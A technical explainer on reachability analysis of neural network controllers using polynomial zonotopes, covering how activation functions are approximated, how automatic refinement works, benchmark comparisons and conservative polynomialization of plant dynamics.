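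Kochdumper and Althoff demonstrate both operations on a function defined by one formula above the parabola $x_2 = 0.5\,x_1^2$ and another below it. They cut a triangle along the parabola, map each piece with a second-order Taylor polynomial plus an interval for the error, and take the union of the results. The computation took 0.63 seconds on a laptop-class processor, but the example has only two dimensions and involves one intersection step and one union.

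Intersections and unions increase the size of the representation. A plain polynomial zonotope in two dimensions with two factors and three generators requires storing 14 numbers. The intersection of two such sets requires 58, and intersecting the result with a third requires 120, even after merging equal terms. Unions grow faster because the number of terms in their equations includes the product of the two sets' factor counts. The union of two unconstrained sets with 20 factors each produces 884 terms before merging.

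Constraints also make a set harder to evaluate. Any choice of factors between -1 and 1 gives a point in an unconstrained polynomial zonotope, but finding a point in a constrained one requires solving a system of polynomial equations. The intersection formula returns a description even when the two sets do not intersect. The closed-loop method of Kochdumper and colleagues uses the unconstrained form.

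## Passing the set through ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Neuron $j$ in layer $i$ forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a bias and applies an activation function $\mu$:

$$y_{i(j)} = \mu\Big( \sum_{k} W_{i(j,k)}\, y_{i-1(k)} + b_{i(j)} \Big).$$

The weighted sum is an affine map, so polynomial zonotopes represent its result exactly. The activation function is nonlinear, so a tool has to approximate the set it produces. Kochdumper and colleagues treat three activation functions: ReLU, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent $\tanh x$, which rises from -1 to 1. Output neurons often have no activation function, and then the last layer adds no error.

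### One layer at a time

For each neuron, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. Multiply the layer's input set by the neuron's row of weights and add the bias. The result is a polynomial zonotope in one dimension.
2. Compute a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ for this set.
3. Choose a quadratic function $g(x) = a_1x^2 + a_2x + a_3$ that is close to $\mu$ on $[l,u]$.
4. Compute the image of the one-dimensional set under $g$.
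5. Find numbers $\underline{d}$ and $\overline{d}$ such that $\mu(x) - g(x)$ lies between them for every $x$ in $[l,u]$.

After processing the layer's last neuron, the software stacks the one-dimensional images as the rows of one set and adds the error intervals. Each interval contributes one independent generator, whose only non-zero entry is in the corresponding neuron's row. The resulting set is the input to the next layer.

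Stacking works because all neurons in a layer start from the same set, so their images have the same exponent matrix, and terms from different neurons can still cancel in the next layer.

The result contains every true output as long as $[l,u]$ contains every true input, since $\mu(x)$ then equals $g(x)$ plus an error between $\underline{d}$ and $\overline{d}$. The bounds don't have to be tight. Finding the exact range of a polynomial zonotope for every neuron would take too long, so Kochdumper and colleagues use the range of its enclosing zonotope. In one dimension this comes to

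$$l = c + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \min(G_{(i)},0) - \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} |G_{(i)}| - \sum_j |G_{I(j)}|,$$

$$u = c + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \max(G_{(i)},0) + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} |G_{(i)}| + \sum_j |G_{I(j)}|,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ again contains the generators with only even exponents and $\mathcal{K}$ the others. Loose bounds do cost accuracy, because $g$ then has to fit the activation function over a wider interval than necessary.

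### ReLU neurons

If $l \ge 0$, a ReLU neuron returns its input unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it returns 0. The algorithm uses $g(x)=x$ or $g(x)=0$ in these cases, with no approximation error. Only neurons with $l < 0 < u$ need an approximation.

For these neurons, Kochdumper and colleagues derive a closed form from three conditions: $g(l)=0$, $g'(l)=0$ and $g(u)=u$. The solution is a parabola that touches the horizontal axis at $l$ and meets the ReLU function again at $u$:

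$$g(x) = \frac{u\,(x-l)^2}{(u-l)^2}.$$

To bound the error of this or any other quadratic, the algorithm splits the interval at 0. On $[l,0]$ the difference is $d(x) = -g(x)$, and on $[0,u]$ it is $d(x) = x - g(x)$. Both pieces are quadratic, so each reaches its largest and smallest values either at the ends of its interval or where its derivative is zero. The derivative is zero at $-a_2/(2a_1)$ for the left piece and at $(1-a_2)/(2a_1)$ for the right one. The algorithm considers each of these points only if it lies inside that piece's interval.

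On $[-1,1]$, the closed form is $g(x) = (x+1)^2/4$. The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - g(x)$ is $-(x+1)^2/4$ for $x < 0$ and $-(x-1)^2/4$ for $x \ge 0$. It is 0 at $x = \pm 1$ and reaches its minimum of $-0.25$ at $x = 0$, so the error interval is $[-0.25, 0]$.

A linear function is a special case of a quadratic one. Kochdumper and colleagues take theirs from a method that Singh and colleagues published in 2018 for ordinary zonotopes. The straight line from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$ lies above the ReLU function, and the gap is largest at $x=0$, where it is $-ul/(u-l)$. Lowering the line by half this gap spreads the error evenly:

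$$g(x) = \frac{u}{u-l}\,x - \frac{ul}{2(u-l)}, \qquad \underline{d} = \frac{ul}{2(u-l)}, \qquad \overline{d} = -\frac{ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

Since $l$ is negative, $\underline{d}$ is negative and $\overline{d}$ is positive. On $[-1,1]$ the line is $0.5x + 0.25$ and the error interval is $[-0.25, 0.25]$, twice as wide as for the parabola. Kochdumper and colleagues swap the two bounds here and in the corresponding formula for sigmoid and tanh. This doesn't change the computed set, because the interval is symmetric and an independent generator describes the same segment with either sign. It would affect a program that compares approximations by $\overline{d}-\underline{d}$, because the linear one would appear to have a negative width and the program would always choose it.

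The third option is polynomial regression. The software takes $N$ evenly spaced samples $x_i$ from $[l,u]$ and minimises the average squared distance:

$$\min_{a_1,a_2,a_3} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( \mu(x_i) - a_1x_i^2 - a_2x_i - a_3 \big)^2.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an explicit solution. Kochdumper and colleagues use only ten samples. This is safe because the guarantee comes from the error bounds, which the algorithm computes afterwards for whatever polynomial the regression returns.

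The best choice depends on where zero lies in the interval. The table gives the width of the error interval for three cases, using ten regression samples, including both endpoints.

| Input interval | Closed form | Linear | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 1]$ | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.147 |
| $[-0.1, 1]$ | 0.211 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| $[-1, 0.1]$ | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.080 |

On $[-0.1,1]$ the ReLU function is almost a straight line, but the closed-form approximation must still have slope zero where it meets the axis at $x=-0.1$. It therefore falls below the line $y=x$ by up to 0.2025, at $x=0.505$, and exceeds the ReLU function by about 0.008 at $x=0$. The linear approximation has the narrower error interval whenever $|l|$ is less than about $0.225\,u$.

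Kochdumper and colleagues describe the closed form as very precise for nearly symmetric intervals and less accurate when one bound is much larger than the other. However, it is less accurate than the linear form only when $u$ is much larger than $|l|$. When $|l| \ge u$, its error width is $|l|/(u+|l|)$ times that of the linear form, so it is always smaller.

Regression has the narrowest error in all three rows. Yet Kochdumper and colleagues observed in experiments that for ReLU networks the closed form usually encloses the image more tightly than regression does. This may be partly because of how the next layer computes its bounds. On $[-1,1]$ regression gives $0.426x^2 + 0.5x + 0.104$, which has a larger quadratic term than the closed form. The enclosing zonotope bounds the linear and quadratic terms separately, so the next neuron receives a wider interval from regression, $[-0.5, 1.07]$,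 than from the closed form, $[-0.5, 1]$.

#### A small controller

Suppose a controller reads $x = \alpha$ with $\alpha \in [-1,1]$. It has two hidden ReLU neurons with inputs $x$ and $x+1$, whose outputs are $h_1$ and $h_2$, and it returns $u = h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$. The first neuron has bounds of opposite sign, so it needs an approximation. The closed form gives $0.25 + 0.5\alpha + 0.25\alpha^2$, and the error interval $[-0.25,0]$ becomes $-0.125 + 0.125\beta$:

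$$h_1 = 0.125 + 0.5\alpha + 0.25\alpha^2 + 0.125\beta.$$

The second neuron's input lies in $[0,2]$, so $h_2 = 1 + \alpha$ exactly. The terms with $\alpha$ cancel in the output layer, which leaves

$$u = -0.375 + 0.25\alpha^2 + 0.125\beta.$$

The linear approximation gives $u = -0.25 + 0.25\beta$. Both sets of control inputs have the true range, $[-0.5,0]$, so comparing only the bounds of $u$ would show no difference. For any given state, however, the quadratic approximation leaves an uncertainty of 0.25 in the control input, compared with 0.5 for the linear one. The linear approximation also loses all dependence on $x$, whereas the controller computes $0.5|x| - 0.5$. The plant's next state depends on the current state and control input together, so this difference carries over into the next step of the loop.

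### Sigmoid and tanh neurons

Smooth activation functions have no kink at which to split the interval, and they are curved everywhere. Besides regression, Kochdumper and colleagues consider a second-order Taylor expansion around the midpoint $x^* = 0.5(l+u)$:

$$g(x) = \mu(x^*) + \mu'(x^*)(x-x^*) + 0.5\,\mu''(x^*)(x-x^*)^2.$$

The derivatives are easy to compute from the function values. For the sigmoid, $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$ and $\sigma'' = \sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\sigma)$. For the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh' = 1-\tanh^2$ and $\tanh'' = -2\tanh\,(1-\tanh^2)$. The verification tool Verisig 2.0 uses the same expansion for its Taylor models.

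The linear approximation takes the smaller of the two slopes at the ends of the interval, $a_2 = \min(\mu'(l), \mu'(u))$. Sigmoid and tanh are steepest at 0 and flatten out on both sides, so the slope is nowhere on the interval smaller than $a_2$. The difference $\mu(x) - a_2x$ therefore never decreases, and its extremes lie at $l$ and $u$. Choosing $a_3$ to centre the error gives

$$a_3 = 0.5\big(\mu(u)+\mu(l)-a_2(u+l)\big), \qquad \overline{d} = -\underline{d} = 0.5\big(\mu(u)-\mu(l)-a_2(u-l)\big).$$

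#### Bounding the error between samples

The extremes of $d(x) = \mu(x) - g(x)$ have no simple formula for a quadratic $g$, so the algorithm evaluates $d$ at many points. It then uses a limit on how fast $d$ can change to guarantee bounds on $d$ between those points.

The slope of the sigmoid lies between 0 and 0.25, and that of tanh between 0 and 1. Write $\overline{\mu}$ for the upper limit. The derivative of $g$ is the linear function $2a_1x + a_2$, so its smallest value $\underline{g}$ and largest value $\overline{g}$ on $[l,u]$ occur at the ends of the interval. Subtracting the two ranges gives

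$$d'(x) \in [-\overline{g},\ \overline{\mu} - \underline{g}\,], \qquad |d'(x)| \le L = \max\big(|\overline{g}|,\ |\overline{\mu} - \underline{g}|\big).$$

For a chosen precision $\delta$, the algorithm spaces its samples at most $\delta/L$ apart. Between two neighbouring samples $d$ can then change by at most $\delta$, so

$$\min_i d(x_i) - \delta \ \le\ d(x)\ \le\ \max_i d(x_i) + \delta \qquad \text{for all } x \in [l,u].$$

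Each bound is at most $\delta$ looser than the best possible one. Kochdumper and colleagues set $\delta = 0.001$.

For tanh on $[0,2]$, regression with ten samples gives approximately $0.757 + 0.469(x-1) - 0.279(x-1)^2$. The polynomial's slope falls from 1.03 to -0.09, so $L = 1.09$, and the algorithm needs about 2,200 samples to bound the error. It finds an error between about -0.016 and 0.018, a width of 0.034 before adding the margin of 0.001 on each side. The Taylor expansion has an error width of 0.127 because it fits well near $x=1$ but becomes less accurate towards $x=2$. The linear approximation has an error width of 0.82 because the smallest slope on the interval is 0.07.

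(The published formula for the spacing has $\overline{g}$ where $\underline{g}$ belongs. In this example that would give $L = 1.03$. The error bounds would still hold, because every point is within half a spacing of some sample and the margin is twice as large as it needs to be. For a polynomial that falls steeply somewhere on the interval, the misprinted formula could undermine the guarantee.)

For sigmoid and tanh networks, Kochdumper and colleagues found that regression usually does better than the Taylor expansion. They give this as one of two reasons why their enclosures were tighter than those of Taylor models on small random networks with these activations. They also suggest running several methods in parallel for each neuron and keeping the one with the smallest error interval. The ReLU example above shows that this rule does not always pick the best approximation for the whole network.

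*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), which concerns networks that compute on encrypted data, gives two refinements for polynomials of higher degree. For ReLU, it computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the derivative to find the extremes of the polynomial to the left of 0 and of the polynomial minus $x$ to the right. The Remez algorithm uses such error computations to search for the polynomial with the smallest maximum error. Among quadratics on $[-1,1]$, this is $0.5x^2 + 0.5x + 0.0625$, with an error width of 0.125. For smooth functions, the method first constructs a very accurate approximation from several polynomial pieces, with a known error, and then compares the single polynomial with these pieces. Constructing the pieces takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once for each activation function.

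### Where the quadratic image loses information

If the initial set is a box with one dependent factor per coordinate, the image under $g$ is exact in the first hidden layer because there are no independent generators yet. From the second layer on, the set contains independent generators from errors in earlier layers, and the quadratic term multiplies them with every other term.

For a one-dimensional set with offset $c$, dependent part $p(\alpha)$ and independent part $z(\beta)$, the image is

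$$g = a_1c^2 + a_2c + a_3 + (2a_1c+a_2)\big(p(\alpha) + z(\beta)\big) + a_1p(\alpha)^2 + 2a_1\,p(\alpha)\,z(\beta) + a_1z(\beta)^2.$$

Only the last two terms lose information, because each product in them that contains a $\beta_j$ receives a new independent factor.

To see the effect, let the output $h_1$ of the small controller pass through another ReLU neuron with weight 1 and bias 0. The true values of $h_1$ lie between 0 and 1, so this neuron really returns its input unchanged. The algorithm computes the bounds $[-0.5,1]$, however, and therefore has to approximate. The closed form is $g(x) = (x+0.5)^2/2.25$, and the image of $h_1$ is

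$$0.177 + 0.278\alpha + 0.25\alpha^2 + 0.111\alpha^3 + 0.028\alpha^4 + 0.069\beta_1 + 0.056\beta_2 + 0.028\beta_3 + 0.003\beta_4.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the old factor $\beta$, while $\beta_2$ replaces $\alpha\beta$, $\beta_3$ replaces $\alpha^2\beta$ and $\beta_4$ comes from $\beta^2$. Before the replacement, the width that the old error gives the image depends on the state. It is 0.306 at $\alpha = 1$ but only 0.083 at $\alpha = -1$, where the parabola is flatter. After the replacement, the stored set has a width of 0.3125 for every $\alpha$. The approximation error of the second neuron widens the set further.

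A linear approximation avoids the problem because it creates no products. It adds only one generator, for the error, so it is attractive in deep networks, where repeated quadratic maps quickly increase the number of generators.

### A mixed scheme for ACAS Xu

Kochdumper and colleagues combined the two kinds of approximation on ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of networks that advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. They used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the other four. If the resulting enclosure was too large to prove the specification, they split the input set and repeated the computation on each part.

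They chose regression for the quadratic layers, even though they had found that the closed form is usually tighter for ReLU. They ran their tool on the same machine as the 2021 and 2022 verification competitions and took the other tools' times from the published results. The following table compares their tool's times with those of the fastest of thirteen other tools.

| Network | Specification | Polynomial zonotopes | Fastest other tool |
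|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.31 s | Cgdtest, 0.37 s |
| 2.3 | 4 | 0.16 s | nnenum, 0.06 s |
| 3.5 | 3 | 0.32 s | nnenum, 0.05 s |
| 4.5 | 4 | 0.16 s | nnenum, 0.08 s |
| 5.6 | 3 | 0.43 s | nnenum, 0.08 s |

Polynomial zonotopes were fastest in one case and took two to six times as long as nnenum in the other four. Kochdumper and colleagues call these five cases small but representative, and they claim only that their method is about as fast as the best tool on some problems. The comparison is also dated, since the other tools' results are from 2021 and 2022. Because the method splits the inputs, the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the quadratic layers. Splitting is also much less convenient in a control loop, where every part needs its own computation in every later cycle.

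The choice of two quadratic layers was manual. Kochdumper and colleagues left automating the choice between linear and quadratic layers to future research.

### Choosing the degree automatically

*Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) automates this decision and extends it to higher degrees. The algorithm, which never splits the set, starts with a linear approximation for every neuron and computes the output set. If the output set avoids the unsafe outputs, the proof is complete. Otherwise the algorithm raises the degree of the approximation by one for some neurons and recomputes the output set, repeating until the proof succeeds or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

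Choosing which neurons to refine is difficult because the neurons with the largest approximation errors may not be the ones that affect the output most. Ladner and Althoff compared six rules for choosing them. The most successful rule multiplies each neuron's error bound by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly the network's outputs react to a small change in that neuron's input. The algorithm computes the sensitivity from the network's derivatives at a random point of the input set.

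They tested the rules on random sigmoid networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 neurons in each intermediate layer, using ten networks for each of seven depths. The product of error and sensitivity gave the smallest output set in 53 of the 70 networks. These included one of the ten shallowest networks, which alternate two linear and two activation layers, and all ten of the deepest, which have eight of each. The error bound alone tended to direct the refinement to the early layers.

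The algorithm can refine single neurons or whole layers. All rows of a layer share one exponent matrix, so the neuron with the highest degree determines how many generators the layer needs, and raising the other neurons to the same degree adds no more. In the experiments, refining whole layers usually gave better results.

In the first round, every approximation is linear, so a box of inputs produces ordinary zonotopes, whose bounds the software can compute exactly. Later sets are tighter but contain more dependencies. The enclosing zonotope ignores these dependencies, so the bounds it gives can be looser than earlier ones. The algorithm therefore keeps the bounds from all earlier rounds and uses the tightest for each neuron.

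Ladner and Althoff add each neuron's error as a dependent generator, so later polynomials can multiply it without losing its relation to other terms, but each error adds a row to the exponent matrix. They also bound the error by the same magnitude in both directions, which is looser if the error is asymmetric. For the regression polynomial on $[-1,1]$, the error interval $[-0.104, 0.043]$ would widen to $[-0.104, 0.104]$.

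Higher degrees also require faster arithmetic. If $x = 1 + \alpha + 2\alpha^2$, computing $x + x^2$ directly produces ten generators, which merge into the four non-constant terms of $2 + 3\alpha + 7\alpha^2 + 4\alpha^3 + 4\alpha^4$. Ladner and Althoff sort the columns of exponents once and preserve the order through all multiplications, so equal columns stay adjacent and the software can merge them in one pass. Together with the reuse of bounds and the selective refinement, this made their method up to a thousand times faster than a naive version on deep networks. The naive version is a weak baseline because it refines every neuron in every round and has to split sets to obtain usable bounds.

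#### Results on digits and a quadrotor

One experiment used a sigmoid network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has six hidden layers of 200 neurons. The task was to prove that the classification stays correct if every pixel changes by at most 0.012. Ladner and Althoff selected ten images for which linear approximations could prove this, then increased the limit until the linear approximations failed. Refinement still succeeded on these images, in 48 seconds on average. They report six of the larger limits, which range from 0.0125 to 0.0257. Linear approximations also work for part of the increase above 0.012, so refinement accounts for only the rest.

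The closed-loop experiment is more informative for controllers. A neural network must bring a quadrotor to a target region within five seconds. With linear approximations in all layers, the reachable set exploded after a few time steps, and CORA returned "unknown" after 15 seconds. A single round of refinement, which raised the degree in the first activation layer, verified the benchmark in 296 seconds. Ladner and Althoff determined the degrees once, from the initial set, and used them for the entire run. The proof took about twenty times as long as the failed attempt, although a failed attempt ends early when the set explodes. POLAR, the only other tool they knew of that could verify the benchmark, took 1,533 seconds.

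Ladner and Althoff also prove that the enclosure converges to the true output set if the refinement rule is proportional to the approximation error. Convergence requires unlimited rounds, ever finer sampling precision and no limit on the number of generators. In practice, the condition on generators fails first, because ten generators can produce 177,150 at degree five before merging.

### Work since 2023

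High-degree polynomials produce sets that are difficult to bound and to compare with an unsafe region. *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications* (Ladner and Althoff, 2024) simplifies these sets by merging terms with similar exponents. For example, $\alpha^{19}$ and $\alpha^{35}$ are close on $[-1,1]$, so one can replace the other if an independent generator covers the difference. The new set is slightly larger, but its enclosing zonotope can be much smaller than the original's.

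CORA has also moved towards splitting sets for networks without a control loop. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists ACAS Xu among the nine benchmarks that the CORA team entered. The team says that polynomial zonotopes remain the main set format, but that the software can also pass many split sets through the network as a batch of ordinary zonotopes on a graphics processor. When the network runs only once, fast hardware can compensate for the coarser approximation.

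Another way to gain accuracy is to restrict a set's factors with linear inequalities and use these to tighten the factors' ranges. If $\beta_1 + \beta_2 \le -1$, for example, $\beta_1$ cannot exceed 0, because $\beta_2$ is at least -1. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) applies this reasoning to every inequality and every factor, and can repeat it to shrink the ranges further. In one comparison, this method and exact computation of the ranges both verified all instances, but this method took 278 seconds on average and exact computation took 823.

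Methods that don't use polynomials also face the choice of which neurons to approximate more precisely. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) approximates each activation function with straight pieces and considers several versions for each neuron, each with more pieces and a smaller error than the last. It includes networks whose activation functions change during training, for which there is no fixed formula like the closed form for ReLU.

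Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, apply the layer algorithm to networks built as analog circuits, in which small manufacturing differences alter the weights. They describe each weight as a polynomial in two properties of the transistors, plus a small term for all other variation. These quantities become dependent factors that all weights share. Each weight matrix is then a polynomial zonotope too, so the first step of the algorithm multiplies two sets instead of a matrix and a set, while the ReLU step stays the same.

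For the largest example, a convolutional network for handwritten digits, conventional circuit simulation took 84,409 seconds per input, and the set computation took 3.37 seconds. Fitting the weight polynomials took another 12 minutes, but this is done only once for the circuit design. Across the four networks, the sets contained between 97.8% and 99.5% of the simulated variations on average. Some simulations fall outside the sets because the guarantee applies only to the fitted model of the circuit and the chosen range of manufacturing differences.

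Wider ranges also made correct classification harder to prove. Without variation, the convolutional network classified 93% of the test inputs correctly. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues could prove correct classification for 81% when they allowed one standard deviation of variation in the two transistor properties, and for 28% when they allowed three.

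## Passing the set through the controlled system

The network returns a set of control inputs expressed in the same dependent factors as the set of states. The plant step must use both sets together because each state occurs only with the control input that the network computed for it.

### One control cycle

At the start of a control cycle, the closed-loop algorithm of Kochdumper and colleagues has a set of states $\mathcal{R}(t_i)$ and the network's set of control inputs $\mathcal{Y}$. It joins them with the version of the Cartesian product that keeps shared factors, which gives a single set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}(t_i) = \mathcal{R}(t_i) \times \mathcal{Y}$ of states with their commands. It then adds the control inputs to the plant as extra state variables that never change:

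$$\begin{pmatrix} \dot{x}(t) \\ \dot{u}(t) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} f(x(t), u(t), w(t)) \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero derivative holds the controller's output constant until the next reading, so each state in the extended system keeps its own command for the whole cycle. If the algorithm instead passed $\mathcal{Y}$ to the plant as an uncertain input, the command could vary within $\mathcal{Y}$ during the cycle.

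For the pendulum, the extended system has three variables instead of two: the angle, the angular velocity and the torque, with $\ddot{\theta} = 2\sin\theta + 8T$ and $\dot{T} = 0$. Any reachability algorithm for nonlinear systems can process it without any information about the network that produced $T$. The algorithm returns one set for the end of the cycle and one for the time between its start and end. It may divide the cycle into shorter time steps, but the network still runs only once per cycle.

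Finally, multiplying both sets by the matrix $(I\ \ 0)$ removes the rows that belong to the control inputs. This projection does not change the exponent matrix, so the new states are still polynomials in the old factors. The set for the end of the cycle goes back to the network. The sets for the time within each cycle together enclose the whole run.

### A cycle worked by hand

In a simple example, the plant is $\dot{x} = u$ with a control cycle of one second, the controller is $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the initial states lie between -1 and 1. The next state is $x + u$. Negative states stay where they are because their control input is zero, while positive states move exactly to 0, so the true set after one cycle is $[-1,0]$.

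The plant step is exact here because it only multiplies the joined set by the row $(1\ \ 1)$. Any excess must come from the network step or from how the two sets are joined.

If we treat states and commands as unrelated, we add the intervals $[-1,1]$ and $[-1,0]$ and get $[-2,1]$. The lower bound $-2$ combines the state $-1$ with the command $-1$, but the controller returns that command only for the state $1$.

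A zonotope can do better if it keeps the shared factor. With $x = a$, the linear approximation of the ReLU function gives $u = -0.25 - 0.5a + 0.25b$, where $b$ is the factor for the approximation error. The next state is

$$x + u = 0.5a - 0.25 + 0.25b,$$

which lies in $[-1, 0.5]$. The closed-form quadratic approximation gives $u = -0.125 - 0.5a - 0.25a^2 + 0.125b$, so the polynomial zonotope for the next state is

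$$x + u = 0.5a - 0.25a^2 - 0.125 + 0.125b.$$

The part with $a$ rises from -0.75 to 0.25 as $a$ goes from -1 to 1, so the range is $[-1, 0.25]$. The table also shows a second cycle, in which the network receives the set from the first. For the two versions with shared factors, the enclosing zonotope gives the neuron's input bounds in that cycle as $[-1, 0.5]$.

| Method | After one cycle | After two cycles |
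|---|---|---|
| Exact | $[-1, 0]$ | $[-1, 0]$ |
| States and commands unrelated | $[-2, 1]$ | $[-3, 1]$ |
| Zonotope with shared factors | $[-1, 0.5]$ | $[-1, 0.33]$ |
| Polynomial zonotope | $[-1, 0.25]$ | $[-1, 0.18]$ |

After one cycle, the unrelated sets give an interval that is 2 units too wide. Sharing the linear factor removes 1.5 units of the excess, and the quadratic term removes another 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require polynomial zonotopes, because ordinary zonotopes can keep the linear part of the dependency between state and command. Polynomial zonotopes add the nonlinear part.

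*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) bases a verification method on the same distinction. Its symbolic zonotopes label each factor, which preserves linear dependencies between the controller and the plant around the loop. A second version uses polynomial expressions. The method also uses the preserved factors to decide how to split the set of initial states.

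Enclosing the polynomial zonotope in a zonotope can lose the advantage of the quadratic term, because the enclosure bounds $a$ and $a^2$ separately. After one cycle, this gives an upper bound of 0.5, the same as for the ordinary zonotope. After two cycles it gives 0.41, which is worse than the ordinary zonotope's 0.33. The polynomial zonotope itself is the smaller set in both cases, but proving this requires a tighter way to bound its range.

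### Conservative polynomialization

Most plants are nonlinear, so a matrix multiplication is not enough to pass the set through them. For these plants, Kochdumper and colleagues use conservative polynomialization. *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* (Althoff, 2013) introduced this method together with the first polynomial zonotopes.

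An earlier method replaces the plant with a linear system in each time step and treats the error as an uncertain input (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*). This works well for small sets, but the error grows roughly with the square of the set's width, so the method has to split larger sets to limit the error. Polynomialization keeps some of the nonlinear terms instead.

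#### Expanding the dynamics

Let $z$ contain the states and control inputs, measured from an expansion point. A second-order Taylor expansion of the plant has the form

$$\dot{x}_i \in w_i + \sum_j C_{ij}\, z_j + \frac12 \sum_{j,k} D_{ijk}\, z_j z_k \oplus \mathcal{L}_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the value of $f_i$ at the expansion point, and $C$ and $D$ contain its first and second derivatives there. The set $\mathcal{L}_i$, called the Lagrange remainder, bounds the error of the quadratic polynomial. The algorithm computes it with interval arithmetic from the third derivatives over the whole region the system can reach during the time step. Althoff places the expansion point roughly where the centre of the set will be half a time step later.

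In the pendulum, only the term $2\sin\theta$ is nonlinear. Around the centre of the initial angles, $\theta = 1.0875 + \delta$, it becomes

$$2\sin\theta \approx 1.771 + 0.929\,\delta - 0.885\,\delta^2.$$

The initial angles extend 0.0875 to either side. Over this range, the quadratic polynomial is off by at most 0.00012, while the linear one is off by up to 0.0071, almost sixty times as much. Since $\delta = 0.0875\,\alpha_1$, the quadratic term is $-0.0068\,\alpha_1^2$, which a polynomial zonotope can store as one generator.

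#### Solving over one time step

The expanded system is still nonlinear and usually has no solution in closed form. Althoff therefore writes it as a linear system $\dot{x} = Ax + v$, in which $v$ collects the constant and quadratic terms as if they were an input. He divides $v$ into its value at the start of the time step and its change since then. In a linear system the effects of different inputs add up, so after a step of length $r$

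$$x(t_{s+1}) \in e^{Ar} x(t_s) + \Gamma(r)\, v(t_s) \oplus \mathcal{R}^\Delta, \qquad \Gamma(r) = \int_0^r e^{A(r-t)}\,dt.$$

The first two terms form a polynomial in the state at the start of the step. The software evaluates this polynomial on the whole set with a matrix multiplication, a quadratic map and an exact addition. The set $\mathcal{R}^\Delta$ is an ordinary zonotope that covers the change in $v$ during the step, the Lagrange remainder and any disturbances.

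The bounds on these errors depend on which states the system visits during the step, but those states also depend on the errors. The algorithm therefore starts with an estimate of the error set, obtained by slightly enlarging the set from the previous time step. It computes all states the system could visit with errors of that size, then the errors that can occur at those states. If these errors fit inside the estimate, the sets of states and errors are both valid. Otherwise, the algorithm enlarges the new error set and repeats the computation. On Kochdumper and Althoff's benchmarks, this took between one and three rounds per time step.

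#### The effect of the step size

The system $\dot{x} = -x + x^2$ with initial states $x = \alpha_1$, which earlier illustrated exact addition, shows why the time steps have to be short. For a step of 1, the first two terms are $0.368\,\alpha_1 + 0.632\,\alpha_1^2$. For the initial state -1, they give 0.264, but the exact solution is -0.225. The set $\mathcal{R}^\Delta$ has to cover the difference of 0.49.

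For a step of 0.1, the polynomial is $0.905\,\alpha_1 + 0.095\,\alpha_1^2$. It gives -0.810 for the same initial state, while the exact value is -0.826, so the difference shrinks to 0.017. Over this step, no state rises by more than 0.174 or falls by more than 0.025. Treating these movements as unrelated to the initial state gives an $\mathcal{R}^\Delta$ of about $[-0.033, 0.036]$. The enclosure is then $[-0.843, 1.036]$, compared with the true set $[-0.826, 1]$. The algorithm's own result would be slightly larger because it has to find the range of movement by guessing.

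Shorter steps aren't free, because the algorithm needs more of them and each one adds new generators to the set.

#### Why the method needs a non-convex format

The quadratic map usually bends the set in every step. A convex representation would have to fill in the bend each time and would lose much of the expansion's extra accuracy. Althoff developed polynomial zonotopes for this reason. Their dependent generators can represent both polynomial terms of the solution, and their independent generators can represent $\mathcal{R}^\Delta$.

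The format matters less for the sets between time points, because the next step starts from the set at the end of the current one. A loose set between time points therefore affects later steps only slightly, through the error bounds. According to Althoff, one advantage over the Taylor models of the time is that disturbances may vary arbitrarily during a step.

(The 2013 formula for squaring a polynomial zonotope divides its generators into two groups and squares each group separately, but it omits the products between the groups. For the sum of two intervals $[-1,1]$ it gives $[0,2]$, although the square of the sum can reach 4. Althoff's program may have handled this differently. The quadratic map for sparse polynomial zonotopes includes the missing products.)

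### Where Taylor expansions stop working

A Taylor expansion is accurate near its expansion point, but the algorithm needs a polynomial that is accurate across the whole set. Raising the degree doesn't always help. The function $1/(1+x^2)$ is smooth for every real number, yet its Taylor series around 0 diverges for $|x| > 1$ because the function is infinite at the complex numbers $\pm i$. For the same reason, the sigmoid's Taylor series around 0 diverges for $|x| > \pi$.

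Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that this distance limits the width of the sets that Taylor polynomials can handle. They propose Chebyshev interpolation, which fits the polynomial to the whole interval instead of to one point, and keep polynomial zonotopes as the set format. For the sigmoid on $[-4,4]$, the largest error of each polynomial is:

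| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |

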